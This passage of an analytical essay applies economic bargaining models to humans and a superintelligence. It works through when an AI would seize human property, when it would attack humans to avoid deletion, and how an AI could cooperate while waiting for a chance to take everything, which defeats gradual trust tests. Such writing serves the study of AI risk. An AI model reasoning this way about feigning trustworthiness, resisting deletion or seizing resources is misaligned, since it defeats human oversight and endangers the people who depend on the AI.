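When the shares are unequal, the party with the smaller share stops contributing first, because it receives little of any growth and has more to gain by taking some of what the other owns. The party with the larger share keeps contributing for a while and loses share as it does so. In the example, if A starts with one-sixteenth of a pie of 45 and B owns the rest, A grabs from the start. B contributes for five periods and starts grabbing once the pie has reached 95 and A owns 37.5% of it. If they had started with equal shares, the pie would have stopped growing at 85.

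If this applied directly to humans and a superintelligence, humans would break the bargain first, because an AI that owned nearly everything would receive nearly all the benefit of growth and have little left to take. Most writers fear the opposite. The difference arises because Delgado-Vega and Lee assume that both parties are equally good at grabbing, so a small party can take a sixteenth of the whole pie from a large one as easily as the reverse.

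They offer evidence from organisations and markets. In 1961, new money from the Kennedy administration set off a serious conflict within the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, an American civil rights group, over its direction. American cigarette advertising mostly enlarged the whole market while smoking was spreading between 1914 and 1940, but by the 1960s firms were using it to take one another's customers. These cases fit the theory but don't test it closely. In the model, a contribution always adds the same amount, but cigarette advertising may have stopped enlarging the market because there were fewer new smokers left to win over.

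### What happens when the assumptions change

Delgado-Vega and Lee find that growth still stops at the same size if one party is more patient than the other. It also stops if each contribution adds less as the pie grows. In an example where parties can divide their effort between contributing and grabbing, they still can't keep cooperation going at gradually lower levels.

Making grabs harder prolongs cooperation. In the example, if a grab moves one thirty-second of the pie instead of one-sixteenth, the critical size rises from 70 to 150, but cooperation still ends eventually. For growth to continue indefinitely, the fraction a party can grab has to fall quickly as the pie grows. If it falls only with the square root of the pie's size, the amount a party can take still rises without limit, and cooperation ends. Protections for human property would likewise have to limit the absolute amount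 an AI could seize, and tighten as that property became more valuable.

The result is much more fragile if conflict does damage. Delgado-Vega and Lee suppose that a fixed fraction of the pie disappears in each period when both parties grab. Their proof then holds only if this loss is small, less than about 0.3% of the pie per period with the numbers used here and a discount rate of 5%. If conflict destroys a large part of the pie, sufficiently patient parties can keep cooperating, because they now have something to threaten each other with. A war between humans and a superintelligence could easily do that much damage, so the threat of war might preserve a bargain that would fail in the basic model.

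The form of growth matters too. Suppose each contribution enlarges the pie by a fraction h instead of a fixed amount, so that the pie grows by 2h per period when both contribute. If A grabs, both parties grab from then on. With r as the discount rate, A prefers to keep cooperating when

s(1 + 2h)/(r − 2h) ≥ (s + κ)(1 + h)/r.

The left side is the value of a share in a growing pie, and the right side is the value of a larger share in a pie that has stopped growing. The pie's size multiplies both sides, so it cancels, and if cooperation is worthwhile when the pie is 100, it is also worthwhile when the pie is a million. The growth rate needed does depend on patience, as the earlier discussion of the growth-adjusted discount rate suggests. With equal shares and a grab of one-sixteenth of the pie, cooperation is worthwhile only if the pie grows by at least about 0.5% per period at a discount rate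 of 5%, or about 3% at a rate of 30%.

Delgado-Vega and Lee reach the same conclusion in general terms, that slow percentage growth still ends in conflict, while faster growth can continue. It may not, because in the example it is also stable for both parties to grab from the first day. They doubt that exponential growth is realistic, and cite research suggesting that new ideas are getting harder to find. Forecasts of an AI boom usually assume the opposite. But a boom helps the bargain only if cooperation causes the percentage growth.

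### When one party can't defend its share

The stalemate in Delgado-Vega and Lee's model requires each party to be able to protect what it has, and humans facing a superintelligence may be unable to do that. Suppose the AI could take the whole human share at any moment and at no cost, and humans could respond only by ceasing to contribute. Contributing costs humans nothing, so they continue until the AI takes their share. They own half the pie, which yields its owners a total income equal to its full size each year, and they add 10 to it at the end of each year. The AI would add the same amount whether or not it took the human share.

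If the AI waits a year, it gives up that year's income from the human half. In return, the pie is permanently larger by 10, and the AI will eventually own all of that increase. At a discount rate of 5%, an extra 10 a year is worth 200, so the AI waits until the human half yields 200 a year, when the pie has reached 400. At 30%, the extra 10 a year is worth only 33, and the AI takes everything when the pie reaches about 67.

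With fixed contributions, cooperation still ends and the humans lose everything. A more patient AI only delays this, because it lets the property grow before taking it.

Percentage growth can remove the end date even here. Suppose that humans enlarge the pie by a fraction h each year, that nothing else makes it grow, and that h is below r. If the AI leaves humans their share for good, its own share is worth s/(r − h) times the pie's current size, whereas if it seizes everything and growth stops, the whole pie is worth 1/r times that size. Leaving humans alone is at least as good when

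h ≥ r(1 − s).

At a discount rate of 5%, humans who own half the pie have to enlarge it by 2.5% a year to make robbing them unprofitable for the AI. If they own a tenth, 0.5% a year is enough, because the AI has less to gain. At a discount rate of 30%, they need 15% and 3%. A smaller share is safer only if the human contribution doesn't shrink with it.

### Level, direction and form of growth

Each model makes cheating attractive in a different way.

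| Model | Gain from cheating | Loss from cheating | What breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotemberg and Saloner | Highest in a boom | The same in every period | Stakes well above their future average |
| Haltiwanger and Harrington | Highest at the peak | Smaller when demand is about to fall | High stakes with a decline ahead |
| Delgado-Vega and Lee, fixed contributions | Rises with the pie | Doesn't rise with the pie | Growth by fixed amounts |
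| The same game, percentage growth | Rises with the pie | Rises with the pie | Growth too slow for the discount rate |

The absolute size of the stakes breaks an agreement only in the third row, because there the value of future cooperation stays constant. For an agreement between humans and a superintelligence to hold, the human contribution therefore has to compound along with human property.

A bargain can fail even if people become more useful every year. Suppose people hold assets worth 20 that the AI could seize, and these grow by 20% a year. People also contribute 10 a year to the AI, and this rises by 1 each year. If the AI discounts the future at 30% a year, all future contributions are worth 44 at the start, so it prefers to keep the bargain. It still does after six years, when the contributions are worth 64 and the assets 60. After seven years the contributions are worth 68 and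 the assets 72, so the AI would gain more by seizing the assets.

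## Starting small and raising the stakes gradually

In the last example, people's assets grew by 20% a year whether or not anyone chose that. Parties who can choose their stakes may do better by risking little at first and adding more as long as the other side keeps its word. Economists call this gradualism, or starting small. It can sustain cooperation for several different reasons, and rapid growth doesn't affect them all the same way.

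### Finding out whom to trust

A manager who doesn't know whether a new employee will shirk can give him minor jobs first and learn about him without risking much. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, model this as a game. In each round, the first player sets the stakes, from zero to one, and the second player cooperates or betrays her. If he cooperates, both earn the stakes for that round. If he betrays her, the game ends, she loses c times the stakes, and he takes x times the stakes, where only he knows x.

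The variable x is the number of rounds of cooperation that a betrayal is worth to him, written as D/B in earlier sections. If the stakes never change and he discounts at 10% a year, he is trustworthy as long as a betrayal is worth no more to him than ten years of cooperation.

If she could choose only between full stakes and none, she would often have to refuse. Suppose one partner in five is trustworthy and a betrayal at full stakes loses her ten years' gains. Starting at full stakes gives her a one-in-five chance of a relationship worth ten years' gains and a four-in-five chance of losing that amount, so on average she loses six years' gains.

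In the equilibrium that Hua and Watson single out, she starts low. Partners with the largest prizes betray her first, while there is little to take. Each day without a betrayal makes her slightly more confident, so she raises the stakes. When rounds are very short, their equations imply

stakes = (q/F)^(1 + rc),

where q is the fraction of possible partners who are trustworthy and F is the fraction who would still be cooperating by that date. F is 1 at the beginning and has fallen to q by the time only trustworthy partners remain. With r at 10% and c at ten years, the exponent is 2, so her opening stakes are the square of q.

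The table applies their formulas to an example where the untrustworthy partners' prizes are spread evenly between 12 and 30 years' worth of cooperation. The last two columns are in years of gains at full stakes.

| Trustworthy partners | Opening stakes | Years until full stakes | Value to her of starting small | Value of full stakes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 34 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 4% | 88 | 0.4 | −6 |
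| 10% | 1% | 136 | 0.1 | −8 |

Starting small always gives her something. This matches Hua and Watson's account of two earlier papers by Watson, from 1999 and 2002, in which trustworthy partners can reach lasting cooperation however rare they are. But when trustworthy partners are rare, she waits more than a century for full stakes, and the gain is worth almost nothing to her today. People do seem to use this method. In *Starting Small*, by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), players in a two-round laboratory game could choose the stakes, and they started small in order to cooperate.

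### How fast the stakes can rise

The stakes rise slowly because fast growth gives a partner who plans to betray a reason to wait until there is more to take. For example, suppose an opportunist gains nothing from cooperating, can take the whole stake once, and values a unit in the next round at 0.9 units now. If the stakes in four rounds are 1, 2, 4 and 8, they are worth 1, 1.8, 3.2 and 5.8 to him today, so he cooperates until the last round and then takes the 8. His partner learns nothing about him from the first three rounds. If the stakes instead grow by 5% a round, they are worth 1, 0.945, 0.893 and so on, and he betrays at once. He is indifferent between betraying now and waiting when the stakes grow by about 11% a round, which offsets his discounting.

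It also matters who sets the stakes. According to Hua and Watson, Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) has a model in which a lender can't tell a friend from an enemy and increases the loans gradually. In another of Sobel's models, chance sets the stake in each round. Suppose the same opportunist faces a stake of 1 or 10 with equal probability. Waiting for the first 10 is worth about 8.2 to him, so he will stay honest every time the stake is 1. Even a long record of honesty at low stakes is then no evidence of how he will act when the stake is 10.

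Hua and Watson's partner is harder to expose than this opportunist, because he also earns something in every round he waits. He betrays at once only if the stakes grow more slowly than

r − 1/x.

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a partner whose prize is worth 30 years of cooperation reveals itself by defecting if the stakes grow by less than 6.7% a year. The limit is 5% for a prize worth 20 years and 1.7% for one worth 12 years. Nearly trustworthy partners take the longest to detect, so the stakes in the table need decades to reach their full level.

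A higher discount rate shortens the climbs. At 30%, with prizes and losses scaled down to match, the three in the table take about 11, 29 and 45 years. An AI that intends to break its bargain will do so sooner if waiting means giving up a 30% return, but more AIs will have reason to break theirs, because the same return makes a flat bargain worth less.

The speed limit is the growth-adjusted test rearranged. If human holdings and the human contribution both grow at g, D ≤ B/(r − g) is equivalent to g ≥ r − B/D. So if growth is fast enough to make such an AI keep its bargains, it is also too fast for humans to learn what the AI would do if growth stopped.

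In the earlier boom, with a 30% return and 28% growth in both holdings and contribution, every AI with a prize worth less than 50 years of contribution cooperates. When growth stops and the return falls to 5%, the limit drops to 20 years, so an AI with a prize of 30 years breaks the bargain. Until then, it had the same record as an AI with a prize of 10 years, which keeps cooperating.

### The pressure to skip ahead

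Keeping to a slow schedule is difficult for another reason. If every untrustworthy partner betrayed the first player in the first round, she would know by the second round that a partner who hadn't betrayed her was trustworthy, and she would want to go straight to full stakes. But an untrustworthy partner who expected this would cooperate in the first round and betray her in the second. The schedule therefore works only if she won't abandon it once her partner seems trustworthy.

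Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules that she would never want to change partway through, either by skipping ahead or by stalling. Under these schedules, untrustworthy partners drop out gradually, so she always has some doubt left to justify her caution. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), Watson has the partners set the stakes jointly and also finds that a strong condition of this kind singles out the equilibrium in which they start small.

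People dealing with a well-behaved AI would feel the same pressure. If the AI expects them to relax and hand it the power grid after five good years, it gives up little by behaving well for that long. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, since relaxing would be a sensible response to the evidence if the AI hadn't foreseen it.

Screening also assumes that x stays the same. If people's contribution later falls by half while their holdings keep their value, x doubles, and an AI that passed every test honestly may become one that would have failed.

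### Steps that nobody can take back

Starting small can help even partners who know everything about each other. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two sides who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. Disarmament is one of their examples, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild. A side that has destroyed some of its weapons can't punish a cheat by quickly rearming, so it can only refuse to disarm further. If both agreed to disarm completely at once, neither would have anything left to withhold, and each would rather keep its weapons while the other destroyed its own. So they have to disarm in stages, and each side takes the current step to get the other's later ones.

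In a worked example from the paper, a side that cooperates at level c loses c²/2 in every round, and the other side gains c. Both would do best at level 1. If the next round counts 0.8 times as much as the present one, the best path they can sustain starts at 0.4, and each later level equals 0.4 plus the square of the previous level divided by 1.6. The levels rise to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, and gradually approach 0.8. A side would gain 0.08 a round by skipping the first step, 0.045 by skipping the second and about 0.03 by skipping the third. The temptation to skip a step shrinks as cooperation deepens because earlier steps are no longer at risk.

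Cooperation keeps rising but never reaches level 1. Close to that level, another step by both sides adds almost nothing to their combined gain, but a side that skips it still avoids a real sacrifice. In this example the ceiling equals the discount factor, so it is about 0.95 at a discount rate of 5% and 0.77 at 30%. Lockwood and Thomas show that with any smooth payoffs, cooperation stays below the full level however patient the two sides are, though the shortfall becomes negligible as the discount rate approaches zero. If gains and sacrifices instead rise in straight lines up to the full level, sufficiently patient sides approach full cooperation, and less patient ones can't cooperate at all.

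Lockwood and Thomas suggest that Schelling may have been the first to state the idea of starting small and raising the stakes gradually, in 1960. They find the same gradual pattern in Admati and Perry (1991), where people contribute to a shared project over time. The pattern there comes partly from an assumption that the burden of a contribution grows faster than its size.

Humans and an AI could make some trades in small portions, such as cures for computing time, so that neither side is ever owed much. An AI that reveals how to cure a disease can't take the knowledge back, and people who have let it use their computers for a month can't recover the month. But an AI that leaves human property alone can stop doing so at any time. If people give up their defences one by one in return only for the AI's continued restraint, only the humans take irreversible steps, and each step increases what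 the AI could gain by a breach.

### Paying the stronger party later

When a company builds a factory abroad, the host government can seize it, and no court can reliably stop that. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) models the agreements that might survive under these conditions. The government would gain in the short run by taking the factory, but it also wants the company to keep investing, so a self-enforcing agreement may be possible if gains from trade are still to come.

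Delaying the government's share can make such an agreement much stronger, because only payments still owed restrain the government. Suppose the factory is worth 100 to a government that discounts at 10% a year. If the company promises to pay 10 a year forever, the promise is always worth 100, just enough to protect the factory. If it instead promises nothing for seven years and 19.5 a year after that, the promise is also worth 100 today, but its value rises as the first payment approaches and reaches 195 after seven years. At the same cost in present value, the company can safely own nearly twice as much by year seven.

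The company earns most in the early years and less once the government starts collecting. This fits Thomas and Worrall's result that the company's expected future returns decline over time. They connect this decline with Raymond Vernon's "obsolescing bargain", the observation that foreign investors lose bargaining power as an investment ages. Oil companies experienced this on a large scale.

Humans would be in the company's place and a superintelligence in the government's. The superintelligence would have to expect its best rewards later, which is hard to arrange in a boom. At a discount rate of 30%, people would have to contribute 30 a year to protect holdings of 100 if they start next year. If they contribute nothing for the first seven years, they would have to contribute 188 a year from then on. Their ability to contribute would have to grow roughly as fast as the AI's capital over those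 seven years, at a time when machines may be replacing most of what they do.

The deferred reward also has to be something the AI can't seize in the meantime, such as future work or willing consent, and the AI has to believe that it will still want the reward later.

### Who controls the pace

In Hua and Watson's game, the second player can take only a multiple of what the first player chooses to put at stake. Entrusting an AI with one small project limits people's losses in the same way only while the AI is unable to take everything else.

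Suppose the humans own 1,000, put 1 at stake this year, and plan to raise the stake by 5% a year. An opportunistic AI with a discount factor of 0.9 and nothing to gain from cooperating would betray them immediately if the amount at stake were all it could ever take. But suppose it expects to be strong enough to take the full 1,000 in five years. That prospect is worth 590 to it today, so it leaves the 1 alone. Even if it saw only a 1% chance of becoming that strong, the prospect would be worth 5.9, and it would still wait. The humans could follow their schedule exactly and learn nothing from the AI's cooperation, because it is waiting for a chance to take everything.

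As a test of trustworthiness, small trades work best on an AI that doesn't expect to become much more powerful, which isn't really the kind people are worried about. I think this is the most serious difficulty with using small trades to build trust in a superintelligence, though the trades may still be worth making for their own sake.

Growth can also raise the stakes even if the AI gets no stronger and nobody makes a new agreement. For example, land can gain value because the economy needs it for solar panels. Landowners could slow the rise in stakes by selling the land or by keeping their wealth in forms useless to an AI, but they would have to notice the change and act together.

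Getting many parties to hold back together is a separate problem. *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (1982) offers a parallel from international lending and investment. Investors in its model foresee expropriation and change their plans to avoid it. Yet when many of them compete, the host country will still want to expropriate when the time comes, even though it would do better if it could bind itself. A sole investor could invest less to keep the country's temptation low, but when one investor among hundreds does so, it mostly leaves room for the others to invest more. Companies racing to give AIs more responsibility might be in much the same position.

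### When the AI has less to lose

The usual advice to raise the stakes as trust grows suits two parties who increasingly depend on each other. In the trade agreements Chisik (1998) describes, small initial tariff cuts lead countries to specialise and build factories that serve a particular partner. Each country then has more to lose by going back to high tariffs, so they can sustain lower tariffs than they could at the start.

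Unlike the trading countries, a superintelligence in a boom would probably be learning to do without people, while they came to rely on it for food, medicine and defence. Humans might try to copy the trading countries by encouraging it to build things that work only with human cooperation. An AI that understood the purpose could decline, unless those things were also the most productive ones to build.

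The other possibility is to reverse gradualism and lower the human stakes as the AI's dependence falls. Suppose people hold property worth 100. They will contribute 10 next year and 10% less each year after that, and the AI discounts at 10%. The contributions are worth 10/(0.10 + 0.10) = 50 to the AI, so it would seize the property. But suppose people also give the AI a tenth of their remaining property every year. It then receives 20 next year, 18 the year after, and so on, which is worth 20/0.20 = 100. The AI does as well by waiting as by seizing everything, and because the property and the contributions shrink at the same rate, this holds in every later year.

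With these numbers, people's holdings fall to about 35 after ten years and 12 after twenty. If the property also gains 5% a year in value, they have to give away about 14% of it each year to stay on the same path. That is a lot to give up for peace, though people might accept it if the AI's growth let them buy much more with what they kept. This arrangement also works only if the human contribution fades slowly and doesn't end on a date the AI can foresee.

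## Models of humans bargaining with a stronger AI

People who give an AI a tenth of their property every year are paying tribute. This works only while the AI prefers yearly tribute to a single theft. A few recent works directly model this and related choices for humans and AIs. The payoffs in these models mostly stay fixed over time, so the calculations below add growth.

### Trade, tribute and theft

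*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* weakens the human position in four steps. In every version, humans own zinc, the AI wants it to make paperclips, and the AI gives no weight to human welfare.

At the start, a government can still punish the AI. The AI gains more by stealing zinc than by buying it if nobody reacts, but less if the government takes the zinc back and fines the AI or cuts its computing power. The AI therefore buys zinc if it expects punishment. But people also lose something by punishing it. If they lose 10 from a theft and would lose 15 by reversing it, they will let it go, and an AI that knows this will steal. The paper compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because perfect policing would be too expensive. If growth makes the AI harder to punish, people will have to tolerate larger thefts.

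In the next version, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. An AI that steals everything gets a large haul once and much less afterwards, so it may prefer to take little enough that people stay. The ability to leave protects only what people can move, such as skills and machines, not land or mines. It also fails to protect them if the AIs collude or one far outgrows the others.

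People then face a single AI with no way out, and it makes the choice between taxing and stealing described earlier. Let S be what it gets in the year of a theft, T what it collects each year by taxing, and s what it can take in each year after a theft. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit next year, or 1/(1+r). Taxing forever is worth T/(1−δ) and stealing is worth S + δs/(1−δ), so the AI taxes when

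δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the discounted drop in what the AI can take next year, and the right side is the extra it gets by stealing today. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals will skim, except that s is then what it collects after people have fled.

If S is 100, T is 10 and s is 1, the discount factor must be at least 90/99, or about 0.909, which means a discount rate of at most 10%. The paper predicts that a long-lived AI would be patient enough. It also warns that designing AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have suggested as a safety measure, could make them more likely to plunder. A patient AI might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule so that people would dare to produce more. The result offers limited comfort, however, because the paper notes that the same reasoning would lead a slave-owner to feed and educate slaves so that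 they produce more.

The last version is the one-shot game described earlier, which might apply if many AIs had weak claims on the same people. The AI would steal any surplus, so people produce only enough to live on, and an AI that wants more has to pay in advance and collect the zinc later. It does so when

β ≥ I/E,

where E is what the trade is worth to it, I is what it earns by ignoring people and working on something else, and β is the discount factor for the time it has to wait. Suppose I is 8, E is 10 and the wait is a year. An AI with a 5% discount rate pays in advance, because its β is 0.95. At 30%, β is 0.77, so it ignores people and they stay poor. Trading on credit protects only what people have yet to make. It does nothing for land, chips or power stations, which the AI could take today.

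### Adding growth to the choice between taxing and stealing

The paper concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when humans can't punish the AI, humans can't leave, and the AI is impatient. In a boom, even a patient AI can meet the last condition, because it discounts at the return on its investments. At a 30% return, the discount factor is 0.77, well below 0.909, so the AI in the example steals.

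Growth in what people produce could change its mind. As an illustration, suppose a theft today still yields 100, but T and s both grow at a rate g. By stealing, the AI gains 90 now and gives up 9(1+g) next year, with the loss growing at g after that. The theft doesn't pay if

9(1 + g)/(0.30 − g) ≥ 90,

which requires g to be at least 18.2%. So at a 30% return, the AI steals unless its later takings would grow by about 18% a year. Human output would have to grow about that fast too, since the AI couldn't keep raising the tax rate without discouraging production. If its takings grew by only 3% a year, the lost taxes would be worth 34, and taxing would be the better choice only if people had no more than 44 to steal.

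People's property may also grow. If S, T and s all grow at the same rate, the AI faces the same comparison every year. Suppose instead that its takings grow by 20% a year and the amount it could steal grows by 28%. After three years, stealing at once is better for the AI than taxing forever. Waiting is better still, because the property is growing almost as fast in human hands as it would in the AI's, and the AI collects taxes in the meantime. With these numbers, the AI steals after 28 years. An AI that fails the paper's test may therefore still wait a long time before stealing.

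### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein study a less one-sided conflict, in which each side can still hurt the other. They start from present law, which treats an AI as property. Its owners may delete or retrain it, and the state will back them if it resists. An AI whose goals differ from those of humans therefore has reason to disable humans before they disable it, and humans have reason to disable it first. Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs in their model themselves, and they stress that only the order of the numbers matters.

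| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides would be better off at peace than at war. But each gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. In terms of the earlier test, the AI has almost no continuation value, and threatening it with legal penalties adds almost nothing to K because it already expects to be deleted.

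One remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted while humans still make them work. Suppose this right moves 1,500 from humans to the AI when the AI obeys, so humans get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI prefers that to the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer can satisfy both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 3,000.

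Growth could make the remedy fail in a similar way. With the original payoffs, humans can give up at most 2,000 before they would rather leave the AI alone. If the AI grows strong enough to expect more than 2,000 from open war, humans can't offer it enough. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would believe in such a right, because honouring it costs humans money and humans could repeal it later.

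They put more hope in rights to make contracts, own property and sue. In their example of an ordinary sale, the buyer values the goods at 6 and pays 3 for them. Each side ends up with 3, compared with 1 if they don't trade. Without a court, the buyer would do better by taking the goods without paying, and the seller by taking the money without delivering. A court can enforce a deal of this size, and once the two sides expect enough such deals, each has more to gain from trading than from destroying the other.

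If both games are measured in the same units, an AI gains 2,000 by attacking a peaceful partner and 2 from each trade. Without discounting, it would have to expect 1,000 trades for peace to be worth as much as attacking. At a discount rate of 5%, it would need 50 trades a year forever, and at 30%, 300 a year. Fast growth may produce far more trades, but they give the AI a reason to keep the peace only if it still needs humans as partners.

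A known end to trade would be worse for peace than a slow decline. Suppose both sides know that the AI will need nothing from humans after a certain year. They will both attack then, and each expects only 1,000 from the war. In the year before, a surprise attack is worth 5,000 and one more year of trade is worth very little, so both attack that year instead. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, as in Delgado-Vega and Lee's game, so peace fails at the start. If they don't know when trade will end, peace can last, because there is always some chance of many more trades.

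Salib and Goldstein exclude AIs that might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them, and don't claim that trade would restrain such AIs. Growth could make an AI one of these, and a contract signed beforehand wouldn't stop it.

### Dependence and the cost humans can impose

Mohseni asks how much an AI has to depend on humans for a deal to leave both sides better off. This means that humans do better than they did before AI existed, and the AI does better than it would by keeping all the resources and working without human help.

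There is one unit of resources, and humans get a share x of it. The AI produces κ from each unit it keeps, so κ measures its capability. If people cooperate, it produces κ(1−x). If it keeps everything and people don't cooperate, it produces κθ, where θ is its independence from humans. At θ = 0 it can do nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them at all. An AI that doesn't care about people will accept the deal only if

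κ(1 − x) > κθ, or equivalently x < 1 − θ.

Capability multiplies both sides and drops out, which is why only the AI's dependence on humans matters here.

Let x_h be the share of resources people need to live as well as they did before AI. An agreement can benefit both sides only if x_h is less than 1 − θ, where θ is the AI's independence from humans. The share people receive must also be large enough to keep human labour and institutions working. AI can lower x_h by making resources more productive in human hands. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources three times as productive, people need a third of them, and a deal can survive until the AI's independence reaches two-thirds. If AI makes them ten times as productive, people need a tenth, and a deal can survive until independence reaches nine-tenths. Growth can therefore help sustain a deal by making people easier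 to satisfy, but it also weakens the AI's reason to keep one by making human help less necessary.

Humans may also be able to do damage if bargaining fails. Mohseni writes γ for that damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them the share they need only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

Multiplying by κ gives a test close to the one in earlier sections, with κx_h in place of D, κ(1−θ) in place of B and κγ in place of K. All three are yearly amounts here.

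Once the AI is fully independent, the strength of people's threat depends only on γ, the share of the AI's output they can destroy. Suppose people need a tenth of the resources, the AI can produce 1,000, and people can destroy 200 of that. Then γ is 0.2, which is more than a tenth, so the threat works. If the AI's output grows to 10,000 and people can still destroy only 200, γ falls to 0.02 and the threat no longer works. People would need to be able to destroy at least 1,000. A power cut that stops a fixed fraction of all data centres would keep up with growth, but a fixed number of missiles might not.

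Even if a good deal exists, people may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer people only enough to keep them working, or what they could get without a deal if that is more. Mohseni tested over 16,000 combinations of assumptions. In 62% of them, the AI depended on humans enough for a mutually beneficial deal to be possible, but humans ended up better off than before AI in only 37%. These figures depend on the range of assumptions tested and aren't forecasts.

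Competition between AIs can raise the human share up to 1 − θ, at which point the winning AI gains nothing from the partnership. This limits how much people could gain by fleeing to a rival, as they do in the zinc model. If no AI needs people, none will bid for them. Competition between humans lowers that share. If several identical groups can supply the same input, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. The AI may therefore depend heavily on human-made chips even though most chipmakers, and everyone outside the industry, have no leverage over it.

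### Satiable and insatiable goals

In the models so far, the AI has no concern for people. Mohseni adds a parameter α, the weight the AI puts on human welfare, with the remaining 1 − α on its own goal. At α = 0 the AI gives people resources only in return for something, and at α = 1 it cares only about human welfare.

When an AI no longer needs humans and has nearly all the bargaining power, people end up better off than before AI only if α is greater than

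κ/(κ + u′),

where u′ is how much humans would gain from a little more of the resources, measured at the share they need. The AI compares that gain with the κ units of its own goal it would have to give up.

If resources in human hands are three times as productive as before AI, u′ is about 1.1. The AI then needs a weight α of about 0.48 if its capability κ is 1, 0.90 if κ is 10 and 0.99 if κ is 100. The exact numbers depend on how we measure human welfare and the AI's goal, but in any units the required weight approaches 1 as κ rises without limit and u′ stays the same. An AI that cares about people enough to protect them today may therefore give them too little once it can do more with the same land.

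This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As an AI with an insatiable goal becomes more capable, it values an extra unit of resources more, and there is no upper limit to how much more the unit can be worth to the AI than to humans. A paperclip maximiser has such a goal, because better technology lets it make more paperclips from each tonne of metal. An AI with a satiable goal, such as running one city's transport well, might get little from extra metal even with excellent technology.

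In the same set of tests, the AI needed an α of at least 0.9 in about 42% of cases when the value of its goal rose with capability. When that value didn't rise, it never needed that much. Among the cases with a very independent AI, high bargaining power and heavy human losses from conflict, the median requirement was 0.98 if the value rose and 0.51 if it didn't. A moderate amount of concern is therefore enough in many more cases when the AI's goal is satiable, though some concern is usually still necessary. Mohseni thinks the goal's value may not in fact rise with capability, but points out that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal.

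Growth creates another difficulty if many AIs have different goals. Mohseni supposes that AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, which puts those that share with humans at a disadvantage. For example, suppose a selfish AI reinvests all its income, while a generous one gives a tenth to people and reinvests the rest. At a 3% return they grow at 3% and 2.7% a year, and after thirty years the selfish AI has gained about 9% relative to the generous one. At a 30% return they grow at 30% and 27%, and over the same period the selfish AI roughly doubles relative to the generous one. Selfish AIs will spread unless the penalty they expect is at least as large as the share that generous ones give away.

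### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

The models so far are about whether the AI will keep its side of the bargain. But humans might break it first because they expect worse terms later. Goldstein examines this possibility in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, using a bargaining model that the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell helped develop to explain wars between states.

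War destroys things, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose humans have a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. If they fight, humans can expect 56% of the original total (0.7 × 0.8) and the AI can expect 24%. Any settlement that gives humans between 56% and 76% is better for both. War can still happen if the two sides disagree about who would win, which Goldstein thinks is likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. It can also happen if they agree on the odds but can't trust each other to keep the settlement.

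A shift in power creates this second problem. Suppose the humans' chance of winning a war will soon fall to 10%. The AI can promise them 60% of everything forever, but after the shift it will have no reason to give them more than they could then win by fighting. Humans can foresee this, so they may attack while they are still strong. The AI may expect that attack and strike first. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attempt to prevent such a shift.

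A growing economy can make the problem worse even if power shifts no faster. The following example isn't from Goldstein's paper. Suppose the two sides divide a new pot of income every year, and a war now would settle who gets all the pots but destroy a fifth of each. To persuade humans to wait a year, the AI can offer them at most this year's whole pot, which is 44% of a pot more than they could expect by fighting. But in later years the AI will give them only what they could then win in a war, so they lose 0.8% of the value of all later pots for each percentage point their chance of winning falls.

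| Discount rate | Growth of the pot | Value of later pots, in pots of today's size | Largest yearly fall in humans' chances before they attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 20 | 2.8 points |
| 30% | 0% | 3.3 | 16.5 points |
| 30% | 28% | 64 | 0.9 points |

In the last row, almost all the value lies in the future, so even all of this year's income would not make up for a slightly weaker position. A small gap between the discount rate and the growth rate makes an AI more willing to keep a bargain in which the human contribution grows, but here it makes humans less willing to wait. The danger that they won't wait is greatest while they still have a good chance of winning. If their chance is close to zero, they have little to lose by waiting.

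Goldstein notes Fearon's finding that rational parties may be able to manage a gradual shift in power by bargaining, and thinks sudden jumps are more dangerous. He gives three reasons to expect AI power to grow: more data and computing power reliably improve AI systems, some abilities appear abruptly, and AIs may help to improve themselves. He therefore suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting how far AIs can improve other AIs. But an AI might want the right to improve itself as part of any settlement. Granting even a limited right would shift power a little, so the settlement itself would cause the kind of shift it was meant to prevent.

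Halting the development of a more capable and independent AI may be a milder option for humans than war. In Mohseni's two-period model, humans can halt development and keep the agreement they already have, and they do so whenever the next agreement would give them less. This can happen even if some division of the later gains would leave both sides better off than halting, because the AI can't commit to that division.

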